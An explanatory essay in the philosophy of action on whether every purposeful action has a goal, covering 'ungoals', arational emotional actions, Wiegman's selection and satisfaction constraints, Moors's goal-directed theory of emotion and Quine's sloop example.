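# Goals, Problems and Purposeful Action: Whether Every Purpose Has a Goal

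## What is the disagreement about?

In everyday speech, a goal is something a person wants to bring about, and acting on purpose means acting in order to bring something about. On this view, every purposeful action has a goal, almost by definition. The view is harder to apply to people who know only that something is wrong, such as someone who cannot bear their job and starts trying things. That person is plainly acting on purpose. One side of a long-running dispute holds that they have a goal like anyone else, though perhaps one they cannot yet put into words. The other side holds that they have a problem but no goal yet, because "anything but this" does not specify enough to be a goal. The answer matters to philosophers of action, who study what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them, and to psychologists and decision theorists.

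### Tasks and problems

A short version of the dispute took place in the comments under Alicorn's *The First Step is to Admit That You Have a Problem* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. The post distinguishes tasks from problems and defines both in terms of states of affairs, which are ways things are or could be, such as "the roof leaks". A problem is a present or likely future state of affairs that someone finds unacceptable or displeasing. A task is something a person does, or can do, because they predict it will take them from one state of affairs to another they prefer.

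Suppose you want a peanut butter sandwich. If you have the ingredients, tools and know-how, you have a task. If you have no bread, you have a mild problem, because it takes little thought to see that you can solve it with two tasks in a row, getting bread and then making the sandwich. Or suppose you are sad. If you know it is because you have not seen your favourite cousin for a while, and you are able to have the cousin over, then arranging the visit is a task. If you have no idea why you are sad, the sadness is a problem, and finding out why may be another if you are not good at introspection.

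Alicorn's purpose was practical. People solve problems by turning them into tasks, and they lose time when they treat a problem as if it were already a task and agonise over why they can't just do it. Ordinary language doesn't mark the difference, so "I have to clean the grout" may express a task or a problem, depending on whether the speaker knows which household products clean grout and which dissolve it. A lack of resources, factual knowledge or skill can make a "have to" into a problem.

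All of these are shortages of means. The list has no entry for people who don't know what they want to end up with, and Alicorn remarks that the end of a "have to" is easy to name, such as clean grout or a fridge with milk in it. The sandwich example fits this description well. The sadness example fits it less well, because the sad person wants the sadness gone and may not want anything more definite. The definition of a problem covers only the displeasing state, not what would replace it. So the two examples differ on the point that the commenters went on to argue about, although the post doesn't discuss the difference.

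### The "ungoal"

In one commenter's tidier summary, you have a task when you have a goal and a series of operations that will attain it. If you have the goal but know of no such series, you have a problem, which becomes a task once you get the missing information. Another commenter pointed out that what's missing might be a resource rather than information, and the first agreed that the summary had left this out. More significantly, the summary drops the displeasing state of affairs and includes a goal in both definitions, so under these definitions nobody can have a problem without having a goal.

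One objector replied that a problem sometimes has not so much a goal as an "ungoal", an attitude towards a state of affairs that amounts to "I want ~that", where "~" means "not". The objector said this attitude "seems awfully broad to classify as a goal", and that tasks have goals but not all problems do.

The answer was that anyone who acts on purpose is acting towards some goal. They may have to get clearer about that goal before their efforts are much use, "but the goal is there even if you can't state it clearly yet".

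Most other people in the thread assumed there was a goal. One quoted a book by Gause and Weinberg that defines a problem as the difference between things as desired and things as perceived. Another thought the same objective could be framed either as a problem, something undesirable that you want to change, or as a goal, something desirable that you want to see happen. If that is right, an ungoal is just a goal described as a problem. One commenter did support the objector, adding that people are bad at sustaining an effort when they are only trying to escape something.

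The objection is about problems and the answer is about actions, so strictly they do not contradict each other. Many people find it displeasing that they will die, yet do nothing about it. Both commenters could agree that these people have a problem but no goal. The two views conflict only when someone acts on a problem with nothing but an ungoal to guide them. Suppose the person with the unexplained sadness phones a friend, goes for a run and then rearranges the bedroom, in case something helps. The disagreement is over whether these actions have a goal or are purposeful without one.

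Which of these is true depends on three questions that the exchange runs together:

1. Does "not this" count as a goal?
2. Can a goal exist before its owner can state it?
3. Is any action purposeful without a goal?

The answers constrain one another. If "not this" counts as a goal, there is no need to look for a hidden one, because the sad person can say that their goal is to stop being sad. Otherwise, either the person has a more definite goal that they have not managed to state, or people sometimes act on purpose without a goal. The commenter who answered the objection appealed to an unstated goal and did not address the complaint about breadth.

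### Whether "not this" counts as a goal

The complaint can be put in terms of sets of ways things could be. The goal of having a sandwich picks out the set of ways in which you have a sandwich. If B is the set of ways in which the displeasing state holds, "not that" picks out everything outside B, which is usually a very large and mixed set. For example, the ways of not being sad include being content, being numb and being asleep.

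Alicorn's sequel, *The Shadow Question* (2009), shows how mixed the collection can be. Someone owes the library fifty cents on an overdue book and does not have the money. If they set fire to the book, they would owe the library a new copy instead of fifty cents. If they stole fifty cents from a roommate, they could pay the fine but would be a thief. Either way the original complaint no longer applies, but Alicorn thinks it at least misleading to call the theft a solution. Alicorn argues that it is hard to turn a complex problem into tasks you can do without some idea of what you want the world to look like afterwards.

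It is less clear that the library case counts against "not this" as a goal. Perhaps "not this" is so broad that burning the book satisfies it. Or perhaps the debtor also wanted other things all along, such as not owing more and not being a thief, and the bad solutions fail by those standards. Ordinary positive goals are broad in the same way. Alicorn admits to never having specified, when making a sandwich, that doing so should not destroy the Everglades. So breadth alone will not distinguish an ungoal from a goal unless someone can say how broad a goal may be.

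Pure cases may also be rarer than they sound. A commenter on the sequel described being so fed up with a job that they would take "something, anything, other than that", but added that this was not literally true, because a job at the nearest McDonald's would not do. The commenter felt they only wanted to get out of the job, but they also had requirements for the next one.

The disagreement depends largely on what "goal" means. In the broad sense, a goal is any condition that would satisfy the agent if it came about, including the bare condition "not this". In the narrow sense, a goal is a single representation of an outcome that both guides the agent's choice of behaviour and determines when to stop. "Negative want" is a neutral name for the attitude in dispute, an attitude whose whole content is that some state of affairs should not hold.

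Anyone with a negative want has a goal in the broad sense, by definition. Whether they have one in the narrow sense is an open question. Someone who wants not to be sad can at least tell when to stop, because they will no longer feel sad. But it is much harder to see how this want helps them choose between making a phone call and going for a run, whereas wanting a sandwich at least gives them a reason to go to the kitchen.

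Published definitions do not match either sense exactly. *On Having a Goal* reports a complaint by the psychologists Elliot and Fryer that researchers use the word constantly but hardly ever define it. Drawing on the literature, they defined a goal as a cognitive representation of a future object that an organism is "committed to approach or avoid". They add that this representation guides present behaviour and causally influences it. Their definition is close to the narrow sense, but the words "or avoid" include at least some negative cases. It is uncertain how many, because Elliot and Fryer mean something in the future and contrast goal-directed behaviour with an immediate response to a present stimulus, whereas the sad person is already sad.

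*Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* gives a much wider definition, which covers internal representations of desired states of every kind, from the body's set point for temperature to elaborate pictures of how a life should go. It also cites a stricter one, on which goals are desirable states of affairs that the individual "intends to attain through action". The body's set point counts as a goal under the wide definition but presumably not under the strict one, since nobody intends to be at 37 degrees. Neither definition settles whether the ungoal counts as a goal, because both require a desired or desirable state, and the disagreement is over whether "any state but this one" is such a state.

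Plainer definitions have the same problem. *Motives and Goals*, a Noba textbook chapter, describes a goal as our mental idea of how we would like things to turn out, but a person with only a negative want has an idea of how they would like things not to turn out. Garcia and adamShimi, who are among the researchers asking which kinds of artificial intelligence to try to align with human wishes, suggest in *Goal-Directedness* that a goal may be a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. Such an agent may represent the end state, compare it with the current state and plan a path between them. Someone who wants only to be "not sad" has a clear enough starting point but no clear end state to plan for.

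Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the sad person and still disagree about whether there is a goal, because one uses the word broadly and the other narrowly. That part of the dispute is verbal. But agreeing on a definition would not settle how behaviour works, and in particular whether merely rejecting the present situation can guide anyone's choices or whether something else has to guide them.

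### Whether a goal can exist before its owner can state it

"You can't state it clearly yet" can describe several situations. A person may have an outcome in mind but lack the words for it, or may be pursuing one without noticing. Or they may not have settled on any outcome, in which case it is odd to say that a goal is "there".

Pursuing a goal without noticing is the least controversial case. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) gives the example of idle finger movements that the person doesn't notice but that may have the goal of letting go of a candy wrapper. The same entry also describes Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people ordinarily know what their behaviour is for without having to observe themselves. The example fits her view well enough if the person could say what the movements were for as soon as somebody asked. The sad person, by contrast,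 can say that the run is meant to make them feel better, but not what feeling better would take.

*In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* offers a theory of goals that allows for idle ones, which nobody is pursuing yet. It treats a goal as an ordinary mental representation used in a particular way. The same visual image can serve as a belief when the agent takes it to show how the world is, and as a goal when the agent takes it to show how the world should be. The image can serve as a goal before the agent acts on it, so the theory is good support for idle goals. It is weaker support for the commenter's claim, because it requires an image, and someone who has never pictured what would help has no image beyond "not sad".

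Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* loosens a different requirement, that agents be aware of their reasons. Butterfill distinguishes actions that people do because they take them to be reasonable from actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable. In the second kind, the agent need not be aware of having any reasons, but still cares about the outcome. The sad person seems to have no such outcome.

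Suppose that the cousin happens to visit and the sadness lifts. The cause of the sadness was there all along, though the person had not identified it. Showing that seeing the cousin was also their goal all along would take a further argument, because they may have acquired that goal only when they understood the cause.

### Whether an action can be purposeful without a goal

If "purposeful" means "having a goal", then the commenter's claim that all purposeful action is goal-directed is true by definition and uninformative. Some philosophers use the word in nearly this way. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists "purposeful or goal directed activity" as one of several levels of action. Its example, from Harry Frankfurt, is a spider crossing a table. The spider controls its own legs, and its movements are aimed at getting it from one place to another.

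The claim is worth disputing only if purposeful action is defined without reference to goals. One workable definition is behaviour that the agent itself organises and directs, as opposed to a reflex or something that happens to the agent. The spider's walk and the sad person's run fit this definition, but a sneeze does not.

On Donald Davidson's account, every intentional action has an end. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* presents this account as the starting point of the most widespread modern theory. We explain what someone did by citing a desire, which gives the end, and a belief about how the action would serve it. For example, Larry went to Gus the barber because he wanted a haircut and believed he could get one there. The run fits this pattern easily, since the person wanted to stop being sad and believed that running might help. Whether this amounts to a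 goal again depends on whether "not this" is enough of an end.

The same entry mentions a possible exception from Chinese philosophy. On one reading of the *Daode Jing*, the ideal of *wuwei*, or "nonaction", is a way of acting that is conscious and voluntary but not purposeful or goal-oriented. This would be a counterexample to the claim that all action has a goal, but not to the commenter's claim, which was only about purposeful action. Under the looser definition, which requires only that the agent directs the behaviour, *wuwei* might count as purposeful action without a goal. The sad person who tries one thing after another is a more ordinary candidate, and nobody doubts that they are acting on purpose.

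## Does every purposeful action have a goal?

### Acting for a reason

People who hold that every purposeful action has a goal usually begin with what it is to act for a reason. The pairing of a desire with a belief, which explained Larry's trip to the barber, comes from Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Instead of "desire", Davidson used the wider term "pro-attitude", meaning any favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, from a passing urge to a lifelong moral conviction. Pacherie, in *The Role of Emotions in the Explanation of Action*, notes that causal theories of action treat such pairs as both the causes of an action and the reasons for it.

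In Davidson's pattern, the agent can favour the action itself, so someone who hums because they feel like humming fits the pattern without wanting anything to come of it. Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, points out that Davidson did not explicitly try to reduce reasons to goals.

Michael Smith did. His paper "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987) takes its name from David Hume, who thought that belief alone never moves anyone to act. Smith's argument has three steps:

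1. Whoever has a motivating reason has a goal, along with some idea of how to attain it.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. To be in a state that the world has to fit is to have a desire.

So a motivating reason always includes a desire. Smith also holds that every action has a motivating reason, which means that every action has a goal.

"Fit" is a metaphor, which Smith explains by what happens when a mental state and the world disagree. Suppose I believe there is milk in the fridge, and I also want there to be. I open the door and see none. I stop believing there is milk in the fridge, but I still want there to be, and that desire disposes me to go to the shop.

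By this test, wanting not to be sad is a desire and therefore a goal. If the sad person phones a friend and is still sad afterwards, they still want not to be sad, and they go for a run. So Smith's account supports the commenter who said that the goal is always there. But the argument depends mostly on its first step, which Smith presents as a conceptual truth about reasons. Someone who doubts that acting on purpose requires a goal has no reason to accept that step.

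Elizabeth Anscombe had already noticed in *Intention* (1957) that an action can be intentional without having a goal. She identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If you ask me why I am tapping the table and I answer that I didn't know I was, I reject the question. But if I answer "for no particular reason", I accept the question and say that I have no reason, just as "none" is a valid answer to how much money I have in my pocket. The tapping is then intentional, even though I was not doing it in order to achieve anything. Davidson similarly remarked that sometimes a person's only reason for doing something is that they wanted to.

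Smith's supporters can say that her goal was to tap the table. This preserves the claim that every purposeful action has a goal but makes it much less interesting, because "she had a goal" then means little more than that she acted willingly.

### Kicking the door

Rosalind Hursthouse pressed the point in "Arational Actions" (1991), using things people do in the grip of an emotion. They kick a door out of anger, gouge holes in a portrait of someone they hate, rumple a loved one's hair, jump up and down for joy, cover their face in the dark out of shame, or roll around in a dead wife's clothes. Hursthouse thought that most such actions, though not all, meet three conditions:

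1. The agent does it intentionally.
2. The agent does not do it for a reason. No true statement of the form "she did it in order to …" or "she was trying to …" shows the favourable light in which she saw it.
3. The agent would not have done it without the emotion.

Hursthouse called these actions arational, as opposed to irrational. On her account, the person who gouges the portrait wants to gouge it but does not believe that doing so is a means to something worth having. She considered whether people do these things to express the emotion or to get pleasure, and found that neither explanation fits most cases. She accepted the standard account for someone who runs from a bull.

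Her conclusion is about reasons, and Wiegman connects it to goals. If the door-kicker had wanted some outcome and chosen the kick to get it, there would be a true way to complete the sentence "she kicked the door in order to …". The second condition rules this out, so arational actions, if there are any, have no goal.

Smith replied in 1998 that Hursthouse had overlooked an obvious desire and belief. The widower wants to roll around in his dead wife's clothes and believes he can do so by doing exactly what he is doing. Smith admitted that this explanation is "distinctly unsatisfying", since it leaves one wondering why anybody would want that. Grief explains where the desire came from, but in his view the desire and the belief still make the rolling an action rather than something that merely happens to the man.

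Peter Goldie thought that some of these desires remain puzzling even when we know about the emotion. If Jane hates Joan, we immediately understand why she would want to scratch out Joan's eyes, but not why she would want to scratch a photograph of Joan. Goldie suggested that Jane wishes to attack Joan, is held back by civilised restraint, and imagines attacking her while she attacks the picture. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, object that Jane could imagine all this and sit still. To explain why she scratches the photograph, we must also assume that she desires to scratch it, which is the desire Goldie found puzzling. Goldie conceded that where the object stands for nothing, as when someone kicks a table, the explanation is probably closer to Hursthouse's.

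Sabine Döring (2003) explained these cases without desires. Grief over a mother's death represents it as a loss that no change in the world could put right, so the emotion offers no end to act for. She argued that the feeling itself moves the griever. This raises the question of why some feelings move people and others do not. Scarantino and Nielsen point out that feeling the breeze from a ceiling fan need not make anyone do anything. Wiegman adds that if an emotional feeling is pleasant, the person may be acting to prolong it, and would then have a goal.

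Scarantino and Nielsen have two arguments of their own against Smith. In one, they imagine another widower, who has a fetish for his dead wife's clothes and rolls around in them without grief. He has the same desire and belief as the grieving man, so that desire and belief cannot be what makes the grieving man's action emotional. That seems right, but it doesn't bear on whether the action has a goal, since both men could have the same goal while only one of them grieves.

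Their other argument comes closer. In an example from Craig DeLancey, a man enraged at a dog that attacked his daughter keeps shooting it long after it is clearly dead. If his goal was to kill the dog, he should have stopped by then. Smith could say that the man had some other goal, such as emptying the gun, but he would need a reason other than the fact that the man kept shooting.

Scarantino and Nielsen reject belief-desire pairs but keep goals. On their theory, every emotion comes with a "relational goal". The goal of fear is to avoid something dangerous, and the goal of anger is to remove a blameworthy obstacle. The emotion supplies this goal without the person weighing options, and gives it priority over whatever else the person was doing. Rumpling hair then serves love's goal of closeness, and gouging the portrait symbolically serves hatred's goal.

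But someone who kicks a door after an upsetting call from their boss does nothing, even symbolically, to remove the obstacle. Scarantino and Nielsen compare this to displacement behaviour in animals. A male stickleback that meets a rival at the border of their territories is ready both to attack and to flee, but starts digging instead. They leave the question of what causes displacement to researchers who study animal behaviour. So on their account, most of the actions on Hursthouse's list have some kind of goal, but kicking the door has at best a doubtful one.

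### What a goal has to do

Wiegman thinks this debate stalled because the critics of goals never said how a goal differs from anything else that motivates people. His own account starts with household machines.

A simple clothes dryer runs until its timer ends, whether or not the clothes are dry. It usually dries them, but nothing inside it represents dry clothes. A thermostat, by contrast, compares the temperature of the room with a set point and keeps the heating on until they match. This meets Smith's description of a desire, since a mismatch with the set point persists and disposes the thermostat to change the room. But if that is all a goal takes, pupils have goals when they contract in bright light, and so perhaps do trees when they drop their leaves. Smith wanted goals to separate actions from events like these, so he needs a stricter notion of a goal.

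Wiegman derives the behaviour selection constraint from Smith's remark that an agent with a reason has some idea of the means. Under this constraint, a goal explains behaviour only if the agent selects the behaviour because of information that it will bring the goal closer. If I want a cold beer, I walk to the fridge when I know there is one inside, and go somewhere else when I know the fridge is empty. The thermostat has no such information. It is wired to switch on the heater when the room is cold, whether or not this warms the room. If someone replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would go on cooling a cold room indefinitely.

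Under the satisfaction constraint, if a goal explains some behaviour, the behaviour should, other things being equal, stop once the agent registers that the goal has come about. Wiegman offers this as a prediction, not a strict law, because people sometimes have evidence that they have succeeded but fail to draw the conclusion, and some goals, such as keeping fit, are never completed. The behaviour of the man with the dog plainly violates the constraint, unless his goal was something other than killing it.

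Wiegman uses "goal" in a narrow sense, to mean a single representation that determines both which behaviour an agent chooses and when it stops. He does so because, when we say that someone went to the fridge for a beer, we expect to be able to predict both what they would have done had the beer been elsewhere and when they would have stopped looking. A single representation lets us make both predictions. If one thing in the agent determined the choice of behaviour and something unrelated determined when to stop, we could not name any single state of affairs that the agent was trying to bring about. Smith does not separate these two roles, and Wiegman argues that once we do, we can imagine an agent in which different things fill them.

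### Anger without a goal

He thinks people are such agents when they are angry or afraid. According to an influential theory, some emotions are evolved responses that, once triggered, run to completion with little interference, like the dryer. Wiegman objects that such a response would be useless against a predator. A fleeing animal has to keep adjusting to what the predator does, so at least some emotions must work by feedback.

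In his model, one mechanism monitors the surroundings for signs of a certain kind of trouble. When it detects them, it triggers another mechanism, which produces a general tendency such as "get away" or "move against". The ordinary systems that control movement then determine the specific movements. The tendency lasts until the signs change. This arrangement exists because it helped ancestors survive, but the person need not know its purpose, just as the thermostat contains no representation of a warm room. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, similarly distinguishes functions that the agent does not represent from true goals that drive intentional action.

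In anger, the satisfaction condition differs from the selection criterion. Wiegman borrows an evolutionary theory on which people keep track of how much others care about their welfare, measured by how small a benefit would lead someone to make them worse off. A neighbour who lets his dog foul your lawn and walks on has shown that he cares little about your welfare. Anger begins with evidence of this kind, and its satisfaction condition is that the offender shows more regard, for instance by apologising. Its selection criterion is to move against whoever or whatever seems to be in the way, which may not be the person whose apology would help.

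Wiegman takes an example from James Joyce's *Dubliners*. Farrington has disgraced himself at the office, spent his money and twice lost a contest of strength to "a mere boy". He comes home and beats his young son for letting the fire go out. Nothing the child could do would fix what had made Farrington angry.

Psychologists have studied a milder version in the laboratory, called "triggered displaced aggression". Wiegman describes the design used by Pedersen, Gonzales and Miller (2000). An experimenter provoked half the participants by having them solve hard anagrams and call out the answers over jarring music, while a frustrated-sounding voice kept interrupting to tell them to speak up. The other half had easy anagrams, soft music and neutral progress reports. Then a different person, the assistant, took over. For half of each group, the assistant provided a small trigger by making some reading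 mistakes and politely reporting that the participant had scored below average. For the rest, the assistant read correctly and reported an average score. All the participants then rated the assistant, believing that the rating would affect the assistant's chances of a summer internship.

Of the four resulting groups, only the participants who experienced both the provocation and the trigger rated the assistant badly. The trigger made almost no difference to participants who hadn't been provoked earlier, and provocation alone didn't make ratings harsher.

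Wiegman asks what outcome the harsh raters could have wanted. He argues that they weren't trying to censure poor work, because unprovoked participants saw the same mistakes and let them pass. Nor were they simply trying to restore their standing after a humiliation, because participants who had the humiliation without the trigger had the same motive and did nothing. The experiment isn't conclusive, as Wiegman accepts. A defender of goals could say that provocation changes how the mistakes look, so the harsh raters may have wanted to hit back at someone they thought had slighted them. Wiegman finds it unclear why they would see a polite report as a slight, but this does not seem very mysterious, since people in a bad temper take offence easily. We can't tell from the ratings which reading is right, because they record what participants did and not what would have satisfied them. It would help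 to know whether an apology from the experimenter would have softened the ratings more than one from the assistant.

The experiment is harder for Smith to explain if his account has to cover other cases too. If he says that anger always brings the same goal, such as raising one's standing relative to an offender, he has to explain what standing someone hopes to gain over a door that jammed their finger. If he says that anger brings a different goal each time, he needs a way to predict which goal it will be. Otherwise he is fitting a goal to each case after seeing what the person did.

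Wiegman suggests a better option on Smith's behalf, which is that the goal of angry action may simply be to move against whatever is in the way. This accounts for all four groups, because the trigger put the assistant in the way of a good score and only the provoked participants had the tendency. It also satisfies the behaviour selection constraint. In other experiments, angry people have hurt their targets with hot sauce, electric shocks and blasts of noise, and nobody could choose such varied means without some idea of what would count as moving against someone.

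Wiegman answers with the example of someone walking aimlessly. Each footstep lands where the walker directs it, and the walker may head for one landmark after another, yet the walk as a whole has no destination. Moving against the assistant is like one of those steps. We cannot tell from it what would end the anger, so it fails the satisfaction constraint for the episode as a whole. This is a good reply, but if each step has a goal, then so does each aggressive act, and the claim that there is no goal holds only for the longer pattern of behaviour. Whether an action has a goal may therefore depend on how much of what someone does we count as one action.

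Wiegman thinks emotional actions can have goals. Someone who notices that anger is pushing them towards a confrontation, and knows from experience that being treated with more respect would calm them, can act to get that respect. Wiegman links this to Aristotle's idea that appropriate emotion takes practical wisdom. For people who lack this self-knowledge, he proposes that behaviour counts as an action if the agent organised it, whether or not they grasped its aim. This is close to the looser definition of purposeful action, which required only that the agent organise and direct the behaviour. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, raises a related worry that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

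### The two constraints and the sad person

Wiegman does not discuss negative wants, but his constraints apply to them easily enough. He does not make the following application himself.

The sad person's want meets the satisfaction constraint, because they can tell when to stop. The behaviour selection constraint is harder to meet, because they have to choose the run based on information that it will bring them closer to not being sad. In this example, they don't know why they are sad or what would help. Wiegman's angry person is in the reverse position, because they have a definite tendency to move against things but may not know what would end the anger. So his argument about anger doesn't show that the sad person lacks a goal, though it does show how someone could act on purpose while meeting only one of these two constraints.

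But the gap may lie in what the person knows, not in the want being negative. Someone with a headache wants only to be rid of it. They know that aspirin works, so they take an aspirin, and when the headache goes they take no more. That meets both constraints. "Not this" served as a goal in the narrow sense because the person knew a remedy. Conversely, a positive goal gives no guidance to someone who has no idea how to reach it. The original complaint, that an ungoal is too broad, therefore needs qualifying, because a broad want can guide action well if the agent knows one reliable way to satisfy it.

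Wiegman's constraint requires the choice to depend on information about what will help, but he does not say how good the information must be. If the sad person dimly remembers that a run once cheered them up, that could qualify. If they have no such memory, and the run was merely the next thing that came to mind, then the want does not explain why they ran rather than painted the fence. It may still explain why they were trying things at all, since trying things is likelier to help than staying in bed. This reverses the case of the aimless walk, where every step had a goal but the whole walk had none. The sad person's attempts share a goal, but that goal does not determine which things they try. Some feedback devices work in a similar way, changing what they do without any target until a bad condition ends.

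### Whether "goal" can stretch to fit anything

Someone who thinks every purposeful action has a goal can avoid all these difficulties by naming a goal in each case. The door-kicker's goal was to kick the door, the man with the gun meant to go on shooting until his rage was spent, and the sad person wants to stop being sad. Wiegman admits, following Daniel Dennett, that the idea of a goal stretches "without apparent strain" to thermostats. Because goals are so easy to find, it is very hard to prove that any given action had none.

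These are all goals in the broad sense, but if nothing can count as an action without a goal, the claim that every action has one is again true by definition. Decision theory has a similar problem, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

Scarantino and Nielsen raise a similar objection to a different defence, which says that emotional actions come from special beliefs and desires that are unusually strong, bodily or resistant to evidence. They say such a claim becomes "at best trivial and at worst unfalsifiable". Their objection is about the kind of desire rather than what the desire is for, which is Wiegman's concern.

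A critic can also raise the objection against Wiegman. He decided that a goal must be one representation with two functions, and the critic may decline to use the word that way. Psychologists have not settled the question. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, complains that nobody has a mechanistic theory of what goals are, and builds one on the assumption that goals guide intentional actions through criteria, which emphasizes selection. A critic who thinks of goals that way could say that Farrington's goal was to move against his son, and that what would have calmed him is a separate matter.

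Wiegman's best defence is that his constraints allow goal attributions to be proved wrong. Suppose we say that a woman kicked a door because her goal was to kick that door. Then she would have walked round a chair to reach it, and kicking the chair would not have done just as well. If she would have kicked whatever was nearest, we attributed the wrong goal. We can try again with "to kick something", and ask whether slamming a drawer would have served. If a description passes these tests, we have learned what she was after. If every description specific enough to test fails, "she had a goal" means little more than that she did it on purpose. Neither side has run this sort of test on many actions, so we don't know how often the results would support Wiegman.

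### Moors and her critics

The psychologist Agnes Moors has defended a much more ambitious view, that emotional behaviour mostly comes from the same goal-directed process as everything else people do. In *Response Evaluation Theories* (2022), she describes this process as a cycle that starts when a person detects a discrepancy between a stimulus and a goal, which activates a second goal. *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (2026), her main article in an exchange in the journal *Emotion Review*, adds that many such cycles compete, each with its own detection of a discrepancy and selection of a strategy or behaviour. On this view, an emotional episode is one in which a great deal is at stake, and psychologists don't need to treat emotion as a separate kind of cause.

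The rival idea is that a stimulus can trigger a response without the person weighing outcomes. An earlier paper by Moors and colleagues, *The power of Goal-directed Processes*, argues that researchers too readily explain emotional action tendencies this way, and that processes which depend on the value and likelihood of outcomes can also produce them. If this explains the behavior of Pedersen's participants, they marked the assistant down because, at some level, they expected doing so to get them something they valued.

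This view had met objections before the exchange. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* (2025) accepts that emotional episodes involve decision-making but argues that recalcitrant emotions need two kinds of mechanism. Recalcitrant emotions persist against the person's own judgement, as when someone with a snake phobia recoils from a photograph they know is harmless. In a paper on Moors's book *Demystifying Emotions*, Kılıç argues that we need the concept of emotion to explain irrational actions.

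In the 2026 exchange, Scarantino returned to recalcitrance in *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined*, along with cases where emotion leaves people unable to decide at all. He argued that behaviour governed by costs and benefits would not follow these patterns, and that a stimulus-driven process has to be part of the explanation. The snake case does seem hard for Moors, because it isn't clear what a person who knows the photograph is harmless expects to gain by moving away from it. She could answer that a competing cycle with a goal of safety has won, but then she needs independent evidence of that cycle, which is what Wiegman demanded of Smith.

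Other commentators left more room for goals. Stussi and Sander (2026) used the theory to analyse why people seek information. Pacherie proposed two types of goal-directed process and asked whether recognising both would let us keep emotions as a scientific category. Moors replied to five commentaries in *Author Reply* (2026). According to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' publications, the problems she addressed include decisional paralysis, recalcitrance and irrational emotions rooted in a person's identity.

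Much of this exchange is about whether emotions are a distinct kind of cause, which is a separate question from whether emotional actions have goals. Scarantino could be right about stimulus-driven processes and still hold, as he and Nielsen did, that fear has the goal of avoiding danger. Bonard, in *The Belief–Desire Appraisal Theory of Emotion*, keeps emotions but explains them by operations on belief-desire pairs, so a theory can include emotions without excluding desire. Wiegman's position is more radical, because he denies that the evolved aim of an emotion is automatically a goal of the person who has it.

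Moors claims only that "most" behaviour arises from goal-directed cycles. This allows for a few purposeful actions without goals, whereas the commenter on Alicorn's post allowed none. Her theory also assumes there is a goal that the stimulus conflicts with. When someone knows only that they do not want to be sad, that goal would have to be the absence of sadness, and wanting an absence may not be the same as wanting something in its place.

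## Is wanting to be rid of something the same as wanting something else?

If you want a headache to go away, you want there to be no headache. This is the simplest argument that wanting to be rid of something is an ordinary want. To want p not to hold is to want not-p, which, like p, is a state of affairs that can hold or fail to hold.

Massin argues in *Desires, Values and Norms* that wanting something is equivalent to being averse to its absence, and that being averse to something is equivalent to wanting its absence. He argues this because nobody can want something and be indifferent to not having it. If Julie wants to smoke, she cannot be indifferent to not smoking. If she is averse to being in pain, she cannot be indifferent to being free of it.

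Liking and disliking don't convert in this way. People who enjoy reading Stendhal need not suffer when they aren't reading him, and someone who is afraid of bears may feel nothing about their absence. Massin finds the same difference between rules and values. If smoking is forbidden, then not smoking is obligatory, but the absence of a bad thing isn't automatically good. In an example he takes from Chisholm and Sosa, it is bad that there are unhappy egrets, but their absence doesn't make a universe better. He concludes that wants resemble rules. Wanting something involves having the impression that it ought to be so or that one ought to do it.

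Massin gets this result partly by stipulation. He uses "aversion" as a technical term for the opposite of wanting, and he considers wants apart from the feelings that usually come with them. Anyone who thinks the feelings are part of the want has a reason to doubt the equivalence.

The wording of a want proves little. Ayars (2024), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life*, reports Timothy Schroeder's point that someone who wants pie can also say that she wants it not to be the case that she lacks pie. Similarly, "not be broke" and "have money" describe nearly the same states. So the objector under Alicorn's post can't disqualify an ungoal just because it contains a "not", since we could then disqualify any goal by rephrasing it. Conversely, a commenter in the same thread warned that people who turn "not be broke" into "have money" may still be running away from a problem.

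English also makes it unclear whether "not" applies to the wanting or to the thing wanted. "I don't want to move house" could mean only that I have no wish to move, but people nearly always use it to express a negative want, which is a want not to move.

### Relief from slooplessness

Someone who hates their job could get out of it by resigning, getting fired or dying, but they might not want any of these. In general, wanting p to be false doesn't entail wanting any particular way for it to be false.

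The same is true of positive wants, and the logician Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, gave a well-known example. If I say that I want a sloop, which is a kind of sailing boat, I may have a certain sloop in mind. Or I may be after "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Quine called the first the relational sense of wanting and the second the notional sense. With ∃x for "there is some x such that", he first wrote them roughly like this:

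- Relational: ∃x (x is a sloop, and I wish that I have x)
- Notional: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop, and I have x)

Quine was interested in the logic of such sentences, but both sides of the dispute about goals can use his example. Those who think every purposeful action has a goal can point out that the notional want is complete. Its content is a whole proposition, that I have a sloop, which settles when I can stop looking and guides where I look, such as in a boatyard. If people needed a particular object in mind to have a goal, most shopping would have no goal. Quine's phrase also illustrates the negation argument, because relief from lacking a sloop is the same as having one.

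The objector can point out that I may want a sloop without wanting any particular sloop. Likewise, the sad person may want to feel different without wanting to feel any particular other way.

But the sloop-seeker, unlike the sad person, knows what kind of thing would do. Quine's contrast between having a particular thing in mind and having only a kind of thing in mind differs from the contrast between positive and negative wants. A negative want can involve both sides of Quine's contrast, since someone who hates their job wants to be rid of a particular job but may have no particular job in mind to replace it.

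The relational sense may not be the only real kind of wanting. Quine attributed the ambiguity to two senses of verbs such as "want", but Cohen (2008), in a teaching handout on Quine's paper, observes that the two formulas seem to differ only in how much of the sentence the "there is" governs. If that is right, "want" means the same in both, and someone with no particular sloop in mind wants one as literally as anybody else does.

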